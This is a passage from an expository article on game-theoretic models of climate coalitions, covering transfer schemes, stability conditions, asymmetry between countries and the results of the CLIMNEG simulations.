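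No sharing rule can do better than this if the coalition must pass the two stability tests. Members of S\* are also at least as well off as they would be without cooperation, because under positive externalities a member's exit payoff is never lower than its payoff without cooperation.

The 2009 and 2012 versions drop superadditivity and claim the result for every game with positive externalities, which is too broad. The revised proof treats the exit payoffs from the enlarged coalition as the members' payoffs in S\*, but these can differ. Suppose a and b together earn 10 while c, outside, earns 5, and all three together would earn only 8. Any other pair would earn nothing and leave the third country with 1. Without cooperation, every country gets zero. The exit payoffs from the coalition of three are then 1, 1 and 5, so it has a surplus of 1 and c gains by joining. The world total falls from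 15 to 8, and the best coalition with a surplus, that of a and b, is not externally stable. If these were the only countries, they could normally merge, carry on as before and keep the 15, but when there are other outsiders, leakage can make a merger costly.

The gap in the proof matters little in climate models. STACO has no leakage, so a coalition and a newcomer can always merge, keep their old abatement levels, and lose nothing. Superadditivity also held in the six-region model.

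### Why it is only "almost" ideal

In the four-country example, the grand coalition earns 17⅔, but its members' exit payoffs are 4⅓, 7, 3 and 4⅓, which total 18⅔. With equal weights, each country would get a quarter of a unit less than it could get by leaving. No other division can keep all four in the coalition either.

The surplus disappears when the coalition grows from three members to four. When d joins a, b and c, the joint payoff of the four countries rises by 4⅓, from 13⅓ to 17⅔. But leaving also becomes more attractive for the three original members, because a leaver can now free ride on three countries instead of two. Their exit payoffs rise by 7⅔ in total, of which b accounts for 4⅔. This increase exceeds the gain from d's entry and the earlier surplus of 2⅓ combined.

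Eyckmans and Finus expect this pattern in most games with positive externalities and point to the six-region climate model, where the scheme stabilised coalitions of at most four regions. Caparros and Finus (2016) found an exception in public goods for which the weakest contribution determines what everyone gets, such as measures against money laundering. When the countries differ and make optimal transfers, even the grand coalition can be stable.

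The scheme also does not determine which stable coalition countries will form. It makes the best achievable coalition stable, but countries still have to agree to form it, and they may prefer different coalitions. Five coalitions are stable in the example, and they close between 30 percent (a and d) and 75.5 percent of the gap. In the coalition of a, b and c, b can get no more than 4⅔, even if it receives the entire surplus. If c and d formed the coalition instead, b would get 6 as an outsider. That pair is stable, so b could reasonably wait for it, although the world as a whole would get only 8 instead of 13⅓.

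### When outsiders lose

Some coalitions make outsiders worse off as they grow. Members of a customs union abolish tariffs among themselves and charge outsiders a common one, so each new member leaves the remaining outsiders with fewer places to sell on equal terms. A research partnership between firms has a positive externality if outsiders can easily imitate its inventions and so lower their own costs, but a negative one if the knowledge stays inside the partnership, because outsiders then face stronger competitors.

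With negative externalities and superadditivity, every coalition has a surplus of zero or more. If a coalition forms one member at a time, each entry raises the joint payoff by at least what the newcomer was earning outside. The coalition it joins is no larger than the full coalition would be without it. Because outsiders do better when the coalition is smaller, the newcomer was earning at least its exit payoff, which is what it would get by leaving the full coalition. Summed over all members, the joint payoff is therefore at least the sum of the exit payoffs.

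The scheme then gives no member of any coalition a reason to leave, and no outsider a reason to stay out. If indifferent countries join, the grand coalition is the only stable one. Eyckmans and colleagues credit this theorem to Hans-Peter Weikard. The theorem alone doesn't show that the grand coalition is desirable, so they also assume that it has the highest total payoff. They consider this assumption natural because only the grand coalition can take every country's losses into account.

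Even when every country joins, a member may get less than it would if there were no coalition at all. Suppose three countries get 10 each when nobody cooperates. If two of them form a coalition, they get 24 together and the third drops to 2. All three together get 33. Each has an exit payoff of 2, or 6 in total, which leaves a surplus of 27. With equal weights, each country gets 11. With weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent, the payoffs are 15.5, 12.8 and 4.7. The third country then gets less than half what it got without cooperation, but it stays because leaving would give it only 2.

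The choice of weights also matters more with negative externalities. In the coalition of a, b and c, exit payoffs take up about three-quarters of the joint payoff and the weights divide the rest. In the example with negative externalities, the weights divide more than four-fifths of the joint payoff. Stability no longer protects the weaker members, whose payoff depends almost entirely on how the coalition bargains.

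### Weikard's optimal sharing rule

Several economists developed the same idea at about the same time. Weikard circulated his version in 2005 and published it in 2009 as *Cartel Stability under an Optimal Sharing Rule*. In *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*, Weikard and Dellink (2008) give each member its exit payoff plus an amount sᵢ. These amounts add up to the surplus, and none is negative unless the coalition has a deficit. When there is a surplus, this rule allows exactly the same payments as the formula with weights. Weikard's main result is that his rule internally stabilises every coalition that any other rule does, which matches the first property of the almost ideal scheme. Colmer treats the two rules and a similar one by McGinty as a single class.

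Which coalitions count as stable depends partly on what an indifferent outsider does. Weikard and Dellink assume that it joins, while Eyckmans and Finus assume that it stays out. In the four-country example, the coalition of a, b and d has a surplus of zero, so b is indifferent about joining a and d, and a is indifferent about joining b and d. Under Weikard and Dellink's convention, neither pair is stable, and three stable coalitions remain.

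Weikard and Dellink show that the rule is no longer optimal when countries renegotiate, because a country considering leaving must then also weigh what it would get from the next agreement.

### How to set the weights

Since the weights don't affect stability, a coalition can choose them for other reasons. Eyckmans and Finus suggest they may reflect bargaining power or notions of fairness. The population and ability-to-pay rules that did so badly in STACO could be used as weights, but they would divide only the surplus. In the coalition of a, b and c, the weights can move c's payoff only between 1 and 3⅓, out of a total of 9.

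The exit payoffs have no ethical basis. Countries that could gain more by letting others abate receive more, which in STACO favours the rich regions. A government that objects to rewarding threats to free ride will object to most of what the scheme distributes. The practical argument for these payments is that a coalition that withholds them loses the members concerned, and everyone then gets less abatement.

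Eyckmans and colleagues tried to derive the weights from general principles. They proved that equal weights satisfy three conditions: the coalition distributes its whole payoff and outsiders keep theirs; dividing the payoffs from two separate problems gives the same result as dividing their sum; and a member's payment doesn't depend on its name. Their further claim that no other rule satisfies all three is wrong, because splitting the coalition's entire payoff equally also does, and that rule ignores exit payoffs. Within the almost ideal scheme, however, only equal weights make payments independent of members' names. That is a modest argument for equal weights when countries differ in size, since a government representing a billion people may not regard equal treatment of governments as neutral.

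The freedom to choose weights also depends on governments caring only about their own payoff. *Coalition Formation with Cooperation-Enhancing Transfers When Players Are Heterogeneous and Inequality-Averse* (2025) applies the scheme to twelve players who dislike being poorer than others and, less strongly, being richer. Giving each member what it would get by leaving is then still necessary but may not be enough, because a member may leave if it resents how the others divide the surplus. The paper chooses the weights that maximise the members' combined satisfaction, which gives the richest member no share of the surplus. As dislike of being poorer increases, stable coalitions first grow, reaching nine of the twelve players at one setting, and then shrink.

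### Unknown exit payoffs and other exits

The scheme treats every exit payoff as known, but nobody observes these payoffs while the coalition lasts. The members have to estimate them with a model, and each would benefit from a high estimate of its own exit payoff. With equal weights among three members, every unit added to a's estimated exit payoff raises the payment a receives by two-thirds of a unit, at the expense of b and c. If the three members overstated their exit payoffs by more than 2⅓ in total, the calculation would show a deficit, and they might give up on an agreement that could have held.

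Honest errors in estimating exit payoffs can also break up a coalition. With equal weights, each member of that coalition gets 7/9 more than its estimated exit payoff. If member a could get one unit more by leaving than the model predicts, it would leave, even though the true surplus of 1⅓ would be enough to keep everyone in. A large enough weight for a would have prevented this. When exit payoffs are uncertain, the weights do affect stability, because they determine how far each member's exit payoff can be underestimated before that member leaves. This is a practical reason to give the largest weights to the members whose exit payoffs are hardest to estimate.

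The definition of an exit payoff also becomes unclear when several coalitions can exist at once, because a country that leaves might join another coalition or start one with a former outsider. Its payoff depends on how the other countries regroup, which in turn depends on what they expect it to do. Eyckmans and Finus leave this case to future research.

Their first version also mentions several members leaving together, which the stability test doesn't cover. In the four-country example, this doesn't affect the best stable coalition. If two of a, b and c left and formed their own coalition, they would earn at most 3 (b and c) or 1 (either other pair), and the scheme already gives every pair more than that, whatever the weights. The theorems don't guarantee this for other games, so a coalition that no single country wants to leave may still lose two that leave together.

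## Which differences between countries make transfers work

The almost ideal sharing scheme can hold together any coalition that has a surplus, but it cannot create the surplus. In the simple abatement game, a coalition of more than three identical countries always has a deficit. Whether a coalition of differing countries does better depends on how much each gains from abatement, how cheaply each can abate, and how these two properties are spread across the members.

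### Deriving the surplus

Let country i have the payoff

bᵢQ − qᵢ²/(2aᵢ)

where bᵢ is what one unit of abatement, made anywhere, is worth to it. Its marginal cost is qᵢ/aᵢ, so a high aᵢ means cheap abatement. Write A for the sum of the members' aᵢ and B for the sum of their bᵢ.

1. An outsider abates until its marginal cost equals its own benefit, so qᵢ = aᵢbᵢ.
2. A member counts every member's benefit and abates aᵢB. Together the members abate AB, which is worth AB² to them and costs them AB²/2. Their joint payoff is therefore AB²/2.
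3. If member i leaves, the others abate (A − aᵢ)(B − bᵢ) and i abates aᵢbᵢ. Its exit payoff is bᵢ(A − aᵢ)(B − bᵢ) + aᵢbᵢ²/2.
4. Outsiders abate the same amount in either case, so their contribution cancels out.

Subtracting the exit payoffs from the joint payoff gives the surplus:

σ = AB²/2 − Σ[bᵢ(A − aᵢ)(B − bᵢ) + aᵢbᵢ²/2]

Finus and McGinty derive the same expression in other symbols. It is easier to interpret one member at a time. By staying, member i gains

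bᵢ²(A − aᵢ) − aᵢ(B − bᵢ)²/2

and these gains add up to σ. The first term is the value of the abatement that the others would stop doing if i left. The second is what i would save on its own abatement, net of the benefit it gets from that abatement itself. A country with large benefits and expensive abatement therefore has a lot to lose by leaving, and a country with small benefits and cheap abatement has a lot to save.

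### Three groups of four countries

The following numbers are invented for illustration. In each group A = B = 4, so full cooperation is always worth 32 in total.

| Group | Members | bᵢ | aᵢ | Each one's exit payoff | Each one's gain from staying | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4 countries | 1 | 1 | 9.5 | −1.5 | −6.0 |
| Two beneficiaries | 2 beneficiaries | 1.9 | 0.1 | 15.7 | +13.9 | −1.1 |
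| | 2 suppliers | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | −14.4 | |
| One beneficiary | 1 beneficiary | 3.7 | 0.1 | 5.0 | +53.4 | +23.8 |
| | 3 suppliers | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | −9.9 | |

In the group with one beneficiary, no coalition is stable without transfers. Under full cooperation, each of the three suppliers would spend 10.4 on its own abatement, but the abatement of all four countries together is worth only 1.6 to it. With transfers, the only stable coalition is the one with all four countries. The suppliers need a total of 29.6 to stay, and the beneficiary would pay up to 53.4 because the suppliers would cut their abatement from 15.6 to 1.2 if it left.

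Two beneficiaries free-ride on each other. If one leaves, the suppliers keep working for the other, and total abatement falls by only about half. Each beneficiary would therefore pay at most 13.9 to keep the coalition whole, while each supplier needs 14.4 to stay. One beneficiary alone can still keep both suppliers in a coalition. This three-member coalition has a surplus of 6.2 and closes 75 percent of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation. But the beneficiary inside it ends up with at most 8.1 after paying the suppliers, while the one outside gets 15.7 without paying, so each would prefer that the other pay.

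If the two beneficiaries acted as a single country, the surplus would rise from −1.1 to +26. This matters for models such as STACO, which treat all the members of the EU as one region.

### Equal beneficiaries are the obstacle

Collecting the terms of σ by aᵢ shows what decides its sign:

σ = Σ aᵢ × [the sum of the other members' squared benefits − half the square of their summed benefits]

Costs appear only as the weights aᵢ, which are always positive. The bracket depends only on benefits and is positive when the other members' benefits are concentrated among a few of them.

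Suppose that k countries have the same large benefit b from abatement, and that the other countries do all the abating and gain almost nothing from it. The surplus is then roughly Ab²(k − k²/2), which is half of Ab² for one beneficiary, zero for two, and −1.5Ab² for three. With two equal beneficiaries the surplus is so close to zero that, in the example, the suppliers' own small benefits were enough to make it negative.

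A coalition with two main beneficiaries is easier to hold together if their benefits are unequal, because the surplus is then roughly half of A(b₁ − b₂)². In Finus and McGinty's example, two countries with 65 and 30 percent of the benefits can hold the grand coalition together. Splitting the benefits in the two-beneficiary group that way (2.6 and 1.2 instead of 1.9 each) turns its deficit of 1.1 into a surplus of 2.6. In their conclusion, they describe the condition as two players having a sufficiently large share. This is too loose, because the two beneficiaries in the table have 47.5 percent each and their group still has a deficit.

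If all countries have the same benefits, no difference in costs can help. The bracket is then proportional to (s − 1)(3 − s), where s is the number of members, so it is negative above three members whatever the costs are. Finus and McGinty point out that countries with equal benefits already abate where it is cheapest without an agreement, even if their costs differ. Each abates until its marginal cost equals its own benefit, so the marginal cost is the same everywhere. A coalition can lower its total costs by shifting abatement between members only if their benefits differ. That gain goes to members alone, whereas free riders also benefit from the coalition's extra abatement.

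Costs still determine how much the world gains from cooperation. Suppose the single beneficiary also had the cheap abatement, with aᵢ = 3.7 compared with 0.1 for each of the others. The grand coalition's surplus would still be positive, at 1.8. But the beneficiary would do most of the abatement without an agreement, so full cooperation would add only 2.4 to the world total instead of 29.7.

With optimal transfers, any three countries can form an internally stable coalition, because for three members the bracket is half the squared difference between the other two members' benefits and cannot be negative. For larger coalitions with equal costs, Finus and McGinty show that stability depends on a concentration index, the sum of the squares of the members' shares of the coalition's benefits. The index must be at least 0.47 for ten members and 0.49 for twenty, and this threshold approaches 0.5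 as membership grows. A coalition of any size therefore meets the threshold if one member has 71 percent of the benefits.

They are hopeful about climate change because, they argue, a few industrialised countries have large benefit shares and steep costs, while developing countries have cheap abatement and smaller benefits. The paper's subtitle changed from "Diversity Pays!" to "Diversity may pay!" when it appeared in a journal in 2019. STACO's estimates give less reason for hope, because the EU, the USA and Japan are three large beneficiaries of similar size. With STACO's benefit shares, the bracket is negative for all twelve regions, so in the linear game no pattern of costs could give the grand coalition a surplus. A smaller coalition that includes only one or two of the three might have a surplus.

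### Why the published results disagree

Most of the literature agrees that transfers and differences between countries work together. Lessmann and colleagues trace this idea from Barrett's *International cooperation for sale* (2001) through McGinty (2007), who added transfers to Barrett's older framework, to Weikard (2009), in which stronger asymmetry among members raises participation, sometimes to full cooperation. In *Can international environmental cooperation be bought?* (2010), Fuentes-Albero and Rubio compared two types of country that differed in either abatement costs or damages. With transfers, cooperation rose with the differences in damages but not with those in costs, as the bracket implies.

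Researchers disagree more about what happens without transfers. They long assumed that differences between countries would make stable coalitions smaller. In *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2012) found large stable coalitions when countries differed in both damages and the benefits of emitting. But the extra members contributed almost nothing, because they were countries that suffer little from climate change and find it costly to cut emissions. The paper concludes that, without transfers, a small coalition of countries that matter is always better than a large one of countries that don't.

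Finus and McGinty give an example in which a grand coalition of ten countries is stable without any transfers and raises the world's total payoff by half. Two countries receive 43 and 41 percent of the benefits, and the other eight receive 2 percent each. The two can also abate at less than a thousandth of the others' cost, so the countries that benefit most also do most of the abatement. Finus and McGinty attribute the contrast with Pavlova and de Zeeuw's results to the latter's use of only two types of country, which limits how much countries can differ.

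That can't be the whole reason, because two types of country are enough under Finus and McGinty's own stability condition. Ten countries also stay together if two identical ones each have 42 percent of the benefits and the other eight face abatement costs 1,250 times as high. The more likely explanation is the choice of parameter values in each paper. The two papers' results also differ less than they seem to. In the ten-country example, the eight small members do about 0.3 percent of the abatement, and the two large ones could close roughly nine-tenths of the gap as a pair, so the large gains hardly depend on the other eight being members.

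*International Environmental Agreements - Stability with Transfers among Countries* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2018) has the most pessimistic results with transfers. In its model, damage grows with the square of total emissions. There are n countries that suffer high damages and n that suffer low damages, and all benefit equally from emitting. Without transfers, no stable coalition has more than two members. With transfers, one or two high-damage countries can pay all n low-damage countries to join, but a third high-damage country never stays.

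Larger coalitions need larger differences between countries. The table gives the smallest ratio of high to low damages at which each coalition can be stable, when damages are small compared with the benefits of emitting. The last column applies the formula for σ, with equal costs, to the same coalitions.

| Members | Ratio needed, quadratic damages | Ratio needed, linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 high-damage, 10 low-damage | 21 | 21 |
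| 1 high-damage, 100 low-damage | 239 | 239 |
| 2 high-damage, 10 low-damage | 203 | 202 |
| 2 high-damage, 100 low-damage | 36,578 | about 20,000 |

Diamantoudi and colleagues stress their quadratic damage function as the main difference from earlier work. The table suggests it matters little here except in the most extreme case. Their limit of two high-damage members is the same borderline the linear formula gives for equal beneficiaries. The quadratic form also isn't needed to explain why they find no large coalitions without transfers. Their countries differ only in damages, and in Finus and McGinty's linear model, too, differences in benefits alone never produce a stable coalition of more than three unless members pay each other.

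They conclude that large coalitions achieve very little, and their numbers support this. With a hundred countries of each type, transfers enlarge the coalition from 2 members to 102, but global emissions fall only from 199.7 to 199.1. Full cooperation in the same model would reduce them to about 154. The coalition of 102 closes roughly 1 percent of the gap to full cooperation in emissions and under 3 percent in welfare.

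The reason is that 98 of the 100 countries that care most about emissions remain outside. However many low-damage countries the coalition pays to join, it considers only two countries' serious damages when it decides how much to abate. In the four-country group with one beneficiary, the only country that cares much is inside, and the coalition achieves everything possible. The optimists and the pessimists therefore differ mainly in how many large beneficiaries they assume, rather than in their theory, and the number in the real world is an empirical matter.

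Differences can also help with other kinds of problems. For weakest-link goods, Caparros and Finus note that identical countries need no agreement, while countries that differ need one but fail to reach it without transfers. In *Agreeing on public goods or bads*, Ansink and Weikard (2023) model a good that benefits some parties and harms others. The grand coalition in their model is stable unless the parties are identical or nearly so, mainly because an agreement spares them a wasteful contest over how much of the good there should be. STACO-type climate models have no such contest because every region in them gains from abatement.

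### When countries dislike inequality

All these results assume that governments care only about their own payoff. If they also care about how they compare with others, the differences that create a surplus also cause resentment. The model of inequality-averse players mentioned in connection with the sharing scheme comes from *Coalition Formation with Optimal Transfers when Players are Heterogeneous and Inequality Averse* (Rogna and Vogt, 2020). The paper uses a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed to explain why people in experiments turn down unfair offers. Each of the n players has a utility equal to its own payoff, minus α/(n − 1) times the total amount by which richer players are ahead of it, minus β/(n − 1) times the total amount by which poorer players are behind it.

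The players are the twelve regions of RICE, a widely used climate-economy model, and each region's wealth is its GDP per head. Rogna and Vogt set α at 0.833 and β at 0.288, the middle of the ranges that Fehr and Schmidt inferred for individuals. Nobody has estimated these values for countries. The argument for using the individual values is that a government may negotiate on behalf of a median voter with such preferences.

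They compare several ways of dividing the surplus, and every one of them first pays each member its exit payoff. Among selfish countries all of these rules would stabilise the same coalitions. Here they don't. Of the 4,095 possible coalitions, these numbers are internally stable with data for 2015:

| Members share the surplus | Internally stable coalitions |
|---|---|
| (No transfers) | 11 |
| By GDP | 35 |
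| By emissions | 36 |
| By population | 48 |
| By the inverse of emissions | 55 |
| Equally | 66 |
| By the inverse of GDP per head | 100 |
| So as to maximise the members' joint utility | 137 |

This nearly reverses the ranking in STACO, where the weights had to give rich regions enough to stop them from leaving. Here the exit payoffs already keep them in, so the surplus can be used to reduce inequality. For example, the rule that maximises joint utility is the only one of the rules under which a coalition of the EU, China, India and Africa is stable. It makes the EU pay and gives Africa the entire surplus.

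The stable coalitions are still small, with at most four members at the standard values. Rogna and Vogt report that one of these, made up of the USA, China, India and Africa, provides 35 percent of the highest attainable level of abatement. Such figures overstate the coalitions' effect because they include what countries would do anyway. In a run with α at 1.5, abatement already reaches 35.6 percent with a coalition of only Russia and Eurasia, which have little to gain from abatement, and it reaches only 38.5 percent with a coalition of the EU, China, India and Africa.

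Stable coalitions can be much larger when α is higher, meaning that countries resent being poorer more strongly. With α at 2, there are 45 stable coalitions, with up to six members. At 3, there are 104, and the largest have nine members and provide over 95 percent of the attainable abatement. At 4, only seven remain, all of them pairs. Rogna and Vogt find this pattern hard to explain, since α affects how much countries abate, how they divide the surplus and how they judge the result. They also concede that values above 2 may be unlikely. The nine-member coalitions are therefore weak evidence about real agreements. The comparison of sharing rules is more useful, because the rule that maximises joint utility performed best with data for 2015, 2025 and 2035.

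### Evidence from the laboratory

Economists have also run experiments in which people play these games for money. Finus and McGinty cite *Coalition Stability in Public Goods Provision* (McGinty, Milam and Gelves, 2012) as the experimental test of the optimal sharing rule itself. Other experiments examine the underlying theory, with mixed results.

*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* reports that only a few players join when members must take full account of each other's benefits, as the theory predicts. *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* finds that people contribute more when they can form a coalition, and that coalitions grow when the public good is worth more. In the game above, doubling everyone's benefits would quadruple every surplus and deficit but would not change which coalitions are stable, so people seem to respond to the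 value of the good in a way the model leaves out.

A Frankfurt School experiment tested transfers among almost 1,000 participants who differed in wealth and in the cost of cutting emissions. Each group had to reach a common goal to avoid a climate catastrophe. Groups were over 20 percentage points more likely to succeed when the wealthy members could vote to transfer money to the poorer ones. This supports the view that payments help unequal parties cooperate. It is weaker evidence on whether payments stop members from leaving, because groups that missed the goal faced catastrophe, while a country that leaves a coalition in the models loses only some of the abatement.

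## CLIMNEG: six regions and two views of what follows an exit

Economists who use the internal stability test assume that when a country leaves a coalition, the remaining members keep cooperating. A rival school assumes that they stop cooperating altogether, and under that assumption suitable transfers can keep even the grand coalition stable. Both schools have tested their ideas on the same climate model.

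Johan Eyckmans and Henry Tulkens adapted the CLIMNEG World Simulation model, named after a Belgian research network, from RICE. Eyckmans and Finus used this model, which has six regions: the USA, Japan, the EU, China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world. Each region's payoff is its consumption over several centuries, discounted to the present. Unlike STACO, the model includes leakage.

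China and the rest of the world can cut emissions cheaply, Japan can't, and the EU suffers large damages. "The rest of the world" includes India and Brazil but acts as one player, so the model leaves out free riding among the countries in that region. Splitting the world into 18 regions would raise the number of possible coalitions from 57 to about 260,000.

The payoffs in Finus, Rundshagen and Eyckmans (2009), *Simulating a Sequential Coalition Formation Process for the Climate Change Problem*, show a strong temptation to stay outside a coalition. When the USA joins a coalition of Japan, the EU and the former Soviet Union, the four gain 185 billion dollars in total, while China and the rest of the world, which stay outside, gain 2,028 billion.

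### How far payments among members go

*Optimal and Stable International Climate Agreements* (Eyckmans and Tulkens, 2005) compares transfer rules for a coalition of Japan, the EU and the former Soviet Union. This coalition is the model's closest match to the countries that accepted emission limits under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which the USA never ratified. Without transfers, the former Soviet Union would gain by leaving. A rule that guarantees each member only its no-cooperation payoff, plus a share of the gain, keeps the former Soviet Union in but charges Japan so much that Japan would leave. The almost ideal sharing scheme keeps all three in, but the coalition closes only 2.9 percent of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation.

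Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus used the model to look for a better coalition. Following the scheme, they picked the one with the highest world total among those with a surplus. It has four of the six regions: the USA, the EU, China and the rest of the world. According to Eyckmans and Tulkens, it closes 94.5 percent of the gap, and no other stable coalition in the model closes more.

The project's final report, Bréchet, Boucekkine and colleagues (2009), in *Climate, Coalitions and Technology*, lists the stable coalitions under other arrangements, using a later version of the model:

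| Arrangement | Best stable coalition | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| No transfers | USA, EU | 3.0% |
| No transfers, but members can veto newcomers | China, former Soviet Union, rest of the world | 49.3% |
| No-cooperation payoff plus a share of the gain by climate damage | USA, China, rest of the world | 86.3% |
| Almost ideal sharing scheme (earlier version) | USA, EU, China, rest of the world | 94.5% |

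The report tests eleven conventional rules, and six of them stabilise only one coalition each, no more than without transfers. One of those six, the rule in the third row, stabilises a coalition that does very well. This rule has the same form as the rules that failed in STACO, but it gives the largest shares of the gain to the members that suffer most from climate change, which are the ones most tempted to free ride. The veto also achieves much more here than in STACO, where coalitions without transfers closed at most 6 percent of the gap.

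### Money from outside the coalition

Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus also considered adding money from outside the coalition. A coalition with a deficit needs only enough outside money to cover it. In the invented four-country example used earlier to explain the almost ideal scheme, a gift of 1 would hold the grand coalition together. The world total would then be 4⅓ higher than under the best coalition that the members' own payments can hold together. In CLIMNEG, members' payments and outside money together could bring almost all countries into a self-enforcing treaty.

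Outsiders are the obvious donors because they receive so much of the benefit, but each would rather let another one pay. The grand coalition has no outsiders, so the money to hold it together would have to come from a source that no member can cut off by leaving, such as a fund that governments had already filled.

### If everyone stops cooperating

The economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens start from the grand coalition and ask whether any smaller group could do better by breaking away. If no group could, the division of the world's total payoff is in what game theorists call the core. A breakaway group's payoff depends on how the remaining countries respond, and Chander and Tulkens assume that they abandon the agreement and each act alone.

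Their transfers give country i

its payoff with no cooperation + (its marginal damage ÷ the world's marginal damage) × the world's gain from full cooperation

A country's marginal damage is what one more unit of emissions costs it. This is the rule in the third row of the table, applied to all countries at once.

We can easily prove that the rule works in the linear abatement game, where bᵢ is country i's marginal damage and a higher aᵢ means cheaper abatement. N is the set of all countries, and B with a group as its subscript is the sum of that group's benefits.

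1. If a group S cooperates while everyone else acts alone, it gains G(S) = ½ Σ aᵢ(B_S − bᵢ)² over no cooperation, where the sum runs over its members.
2. Full cooperation gains the world G(N), and the transfers give the group a fraction B_S/B_N of that. The group has no reason to break away if G(N)/B_N is at least G(S)/B_S.
3. Each member of the group contributes aᵢ(B − bᵢ)²/(2B) to these two ratios, with B_N in the first and B_S in the second. This expression never falls as B grows, and B_N is larger than B_S. The first ratio also includes contributions from the countries outside the group, so it is at least as large as the second.

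The grand coalition therefore passes this test however much the countries differ. The assumption about exits matters a great deal for the four-country group with two equal beneficiaries, which has a deficit of 1.1. The Chander–Tulkens rule gives each beneficiary 15.2. A beneficiary that left would get 15.7 if the other three carried on, but only 1.3 if they stopped.

When Eyckmans and Tulkens first applied the rule to CLIMNEG in 2003, they found that without transfers, China would lose heavily from full cooperation and the rest of the world slightly. Both regions would have to do a lot of cheap abatement in return for benefits they value little. With the transfers, every region gained and no group could do better on its own.

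Bréchet, Gérard and Tulkens (2010), in *Efficiency vs. stability of climate coalitions*, repeated the exercise with newer data and published the payoffs. These are in billions of 1990 dollars, with small rounding differences:

| Region | Payoff with no cooperation | Change under full cooperation | Transfer | Change after the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 148,266 | +680 | −312 | +368 |
| EU | 108,413 | +473 | −209 | +265 |
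| Rest of the world | 52,326 | −219 | +389 | +170 |
| China | 36,156 | −92 | +196 | +104 |
| Japan | 30,645 | +110 | −42 | +68 |
| Former Soviet Union | 9,745 | +44 | −23 | +21 |
| World | 385,551 | +996 | 0 | +996 |

Without transfers, 18 of the 62 smaller groups (counting single regions as groups) would do better on their own, and each of the 18 includes China or the rest-of-the-world region. With transfers, none of the 62 would do better on its own. The smallest loss from breaking away would then be 21 billion, for the former Soviet Union alone.

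Eyckmans and Tulkens note that a suitable initial allocation of tradable emission permits can achieve any of these transfers, so governments wouldn't have to pay each other directly.

Full cooperation raises the world's discounted consumption by only 0.26 percent, and "94.5 percent of the gap" is a share of a similarly small gain.

### The same regions under the other assumption

Bréchet and colleagues also tested internal stability on these payoffs. The grand coalition has a deficit. Every coalition of two or three regions has a surplus, as do 10 of the 15 coalitions of four. Of the six coalitions of five, only the one without the EU has a surplus. (The paper elsewhere counts five coalitions with a deficit in all, but its own breakdown gives eleven.)

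Leaving out the EU helps because its high damages would push the coalition to abate more, which is costly for the other members. World welfare is almost as high as under the coalition of the USA, the EU, China and the rest of the world.

That earlier winner now has a deficit. The linear formula had suggested that a coalition with two similar beneficiaries would be borderline, and new data were apparently enough to change the result. In *Climate Coalitions*, an earlier version of the paper, Bréchet, Gerard and Tulkens (2007) say they lowered the forecasts of world population and Chinese emissions and raised those of American emissions. They warn that such changes could considerably alter a region's attitude to an agreement. The estimates can also move in the other direction, as in a later comparison of five models, where CLIMNEG produced a stable grand coalition.

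Good coalitions still mix rich and poor regions when the data change. A coalition of the USA, Japan, the EU and the former Soviet Union achieves hardly more than no cooperation. A coalition of China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world does as much for the climate as a coalition of all the regions except the rest of the world, and much more for world welfare.

### Would the others really stop?

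Finus objects that the threat behind the core is not credible, because the remaining members would hurt themselves by carrying it out. Colmer assumes that the remaining members keep cooperating after an exit, and on that assumption finds that the Chander–Tulkens transfers fail the conditions that optimal sharing rules meet.

Chander replied in 2003 that members who look far enough ahead would stop cooperating after an exit. As Eyckmans and Tulkens summarize the argument, a coalition that has lost a member is worse than the full agreement, so each remaining member also has an interest in leaving, and the agreement dissolves.

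This makes sense only if the collapse brings the free rider back. In the ten-country example, the nine countries left after an exit earn 41.5 each if they carry on, 9.5 if they stop and 50 if all ten agree again. If these are yearly payoffs, each of the nine loses 32 in a year of collapse and gains 8.5 a year once cooperation is restored, so they need almost four years to make up for each year of collapse. Patient governments might accept that, but only if they were confident that the collapse would be short, that the free rider would return and that nobody would then try the same thing again.

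Bréchet and colleagues defend the core on different grounds. They call internal stability "a weakly desirable objective" because small coalitions do worse for both welfare and the climate. I don't think this answers Finus, because internal stability is a prediction of what countries will do, and that prediction could be right even if the result is undesirable.

### Negotiating in turn

Both schools decide in advance how countries react to an exit. Other models let the countries work it out as they negotiate.

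In the 2009 simulation by Finus and colleagues, one of the six CLIMNEG regions starts by proposing a coalition, and the regions it names accept or refuse one after another. If all accept, the coalition is permanent and the remaining regions continue without it, so several coalitions can exist at once. A region that refuses may make its own proposal. To prevent endless rounds of offers, a region whose proposal has failed cannot make another until some coalition has formed.

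The outcome depends on who speaks first, so the simulation covers all 720 possible orders. It runs once without transfers and once with the Chander–Tulkens formula applied inside each coalition. The outcomes, which Bréchet and colleagues list in the project's final report, are:

| | Without transfers | With transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different outcomes | 11 | 2 |
| Most common outcome | USA with EU; China with rest of the world | USA, EU, China and rest of the world |
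| Orders that lead to it | 515 | 706 |
| Share of the gap it closes | 78.2% | 94.6% |
| Average over all orders | 77.3% | 94.2% |
| Largest coalition in any outcome | 3 regions | 4 regions |

The grand coalition never forms, but the average without transfers is still far above the 3 percent that the single stable coalition achieved in the simultaneous game. Two rules of the negotiation help explain this. Members cannot leave once they have agreed, so a coalition never has to pass the exit test. And China and the rest of the world can form a coalition without admitting anyone else.

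Speaking early sometimes helps. Without transfers, the USA gets its favourite of the eleven outcomes in 32 speaking orders, and in 30 of those it is one of the first three to speak. But waiting can also help, and a region may even propose a coalition that it expects another region to refuse, so that the other region has to commit itself first.

Finus and colleagues also add a moderator, such as a UN body, that can recommend outcomes but not enforce them. Its recommendations must leave every region at least as well off as it could expect to be without them. Without transfers, the moderator raises the average from 77.3 to 80.4 percent, but it cannot improve the outcome when there are transfers.

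### Countries that foresee the whole outcome

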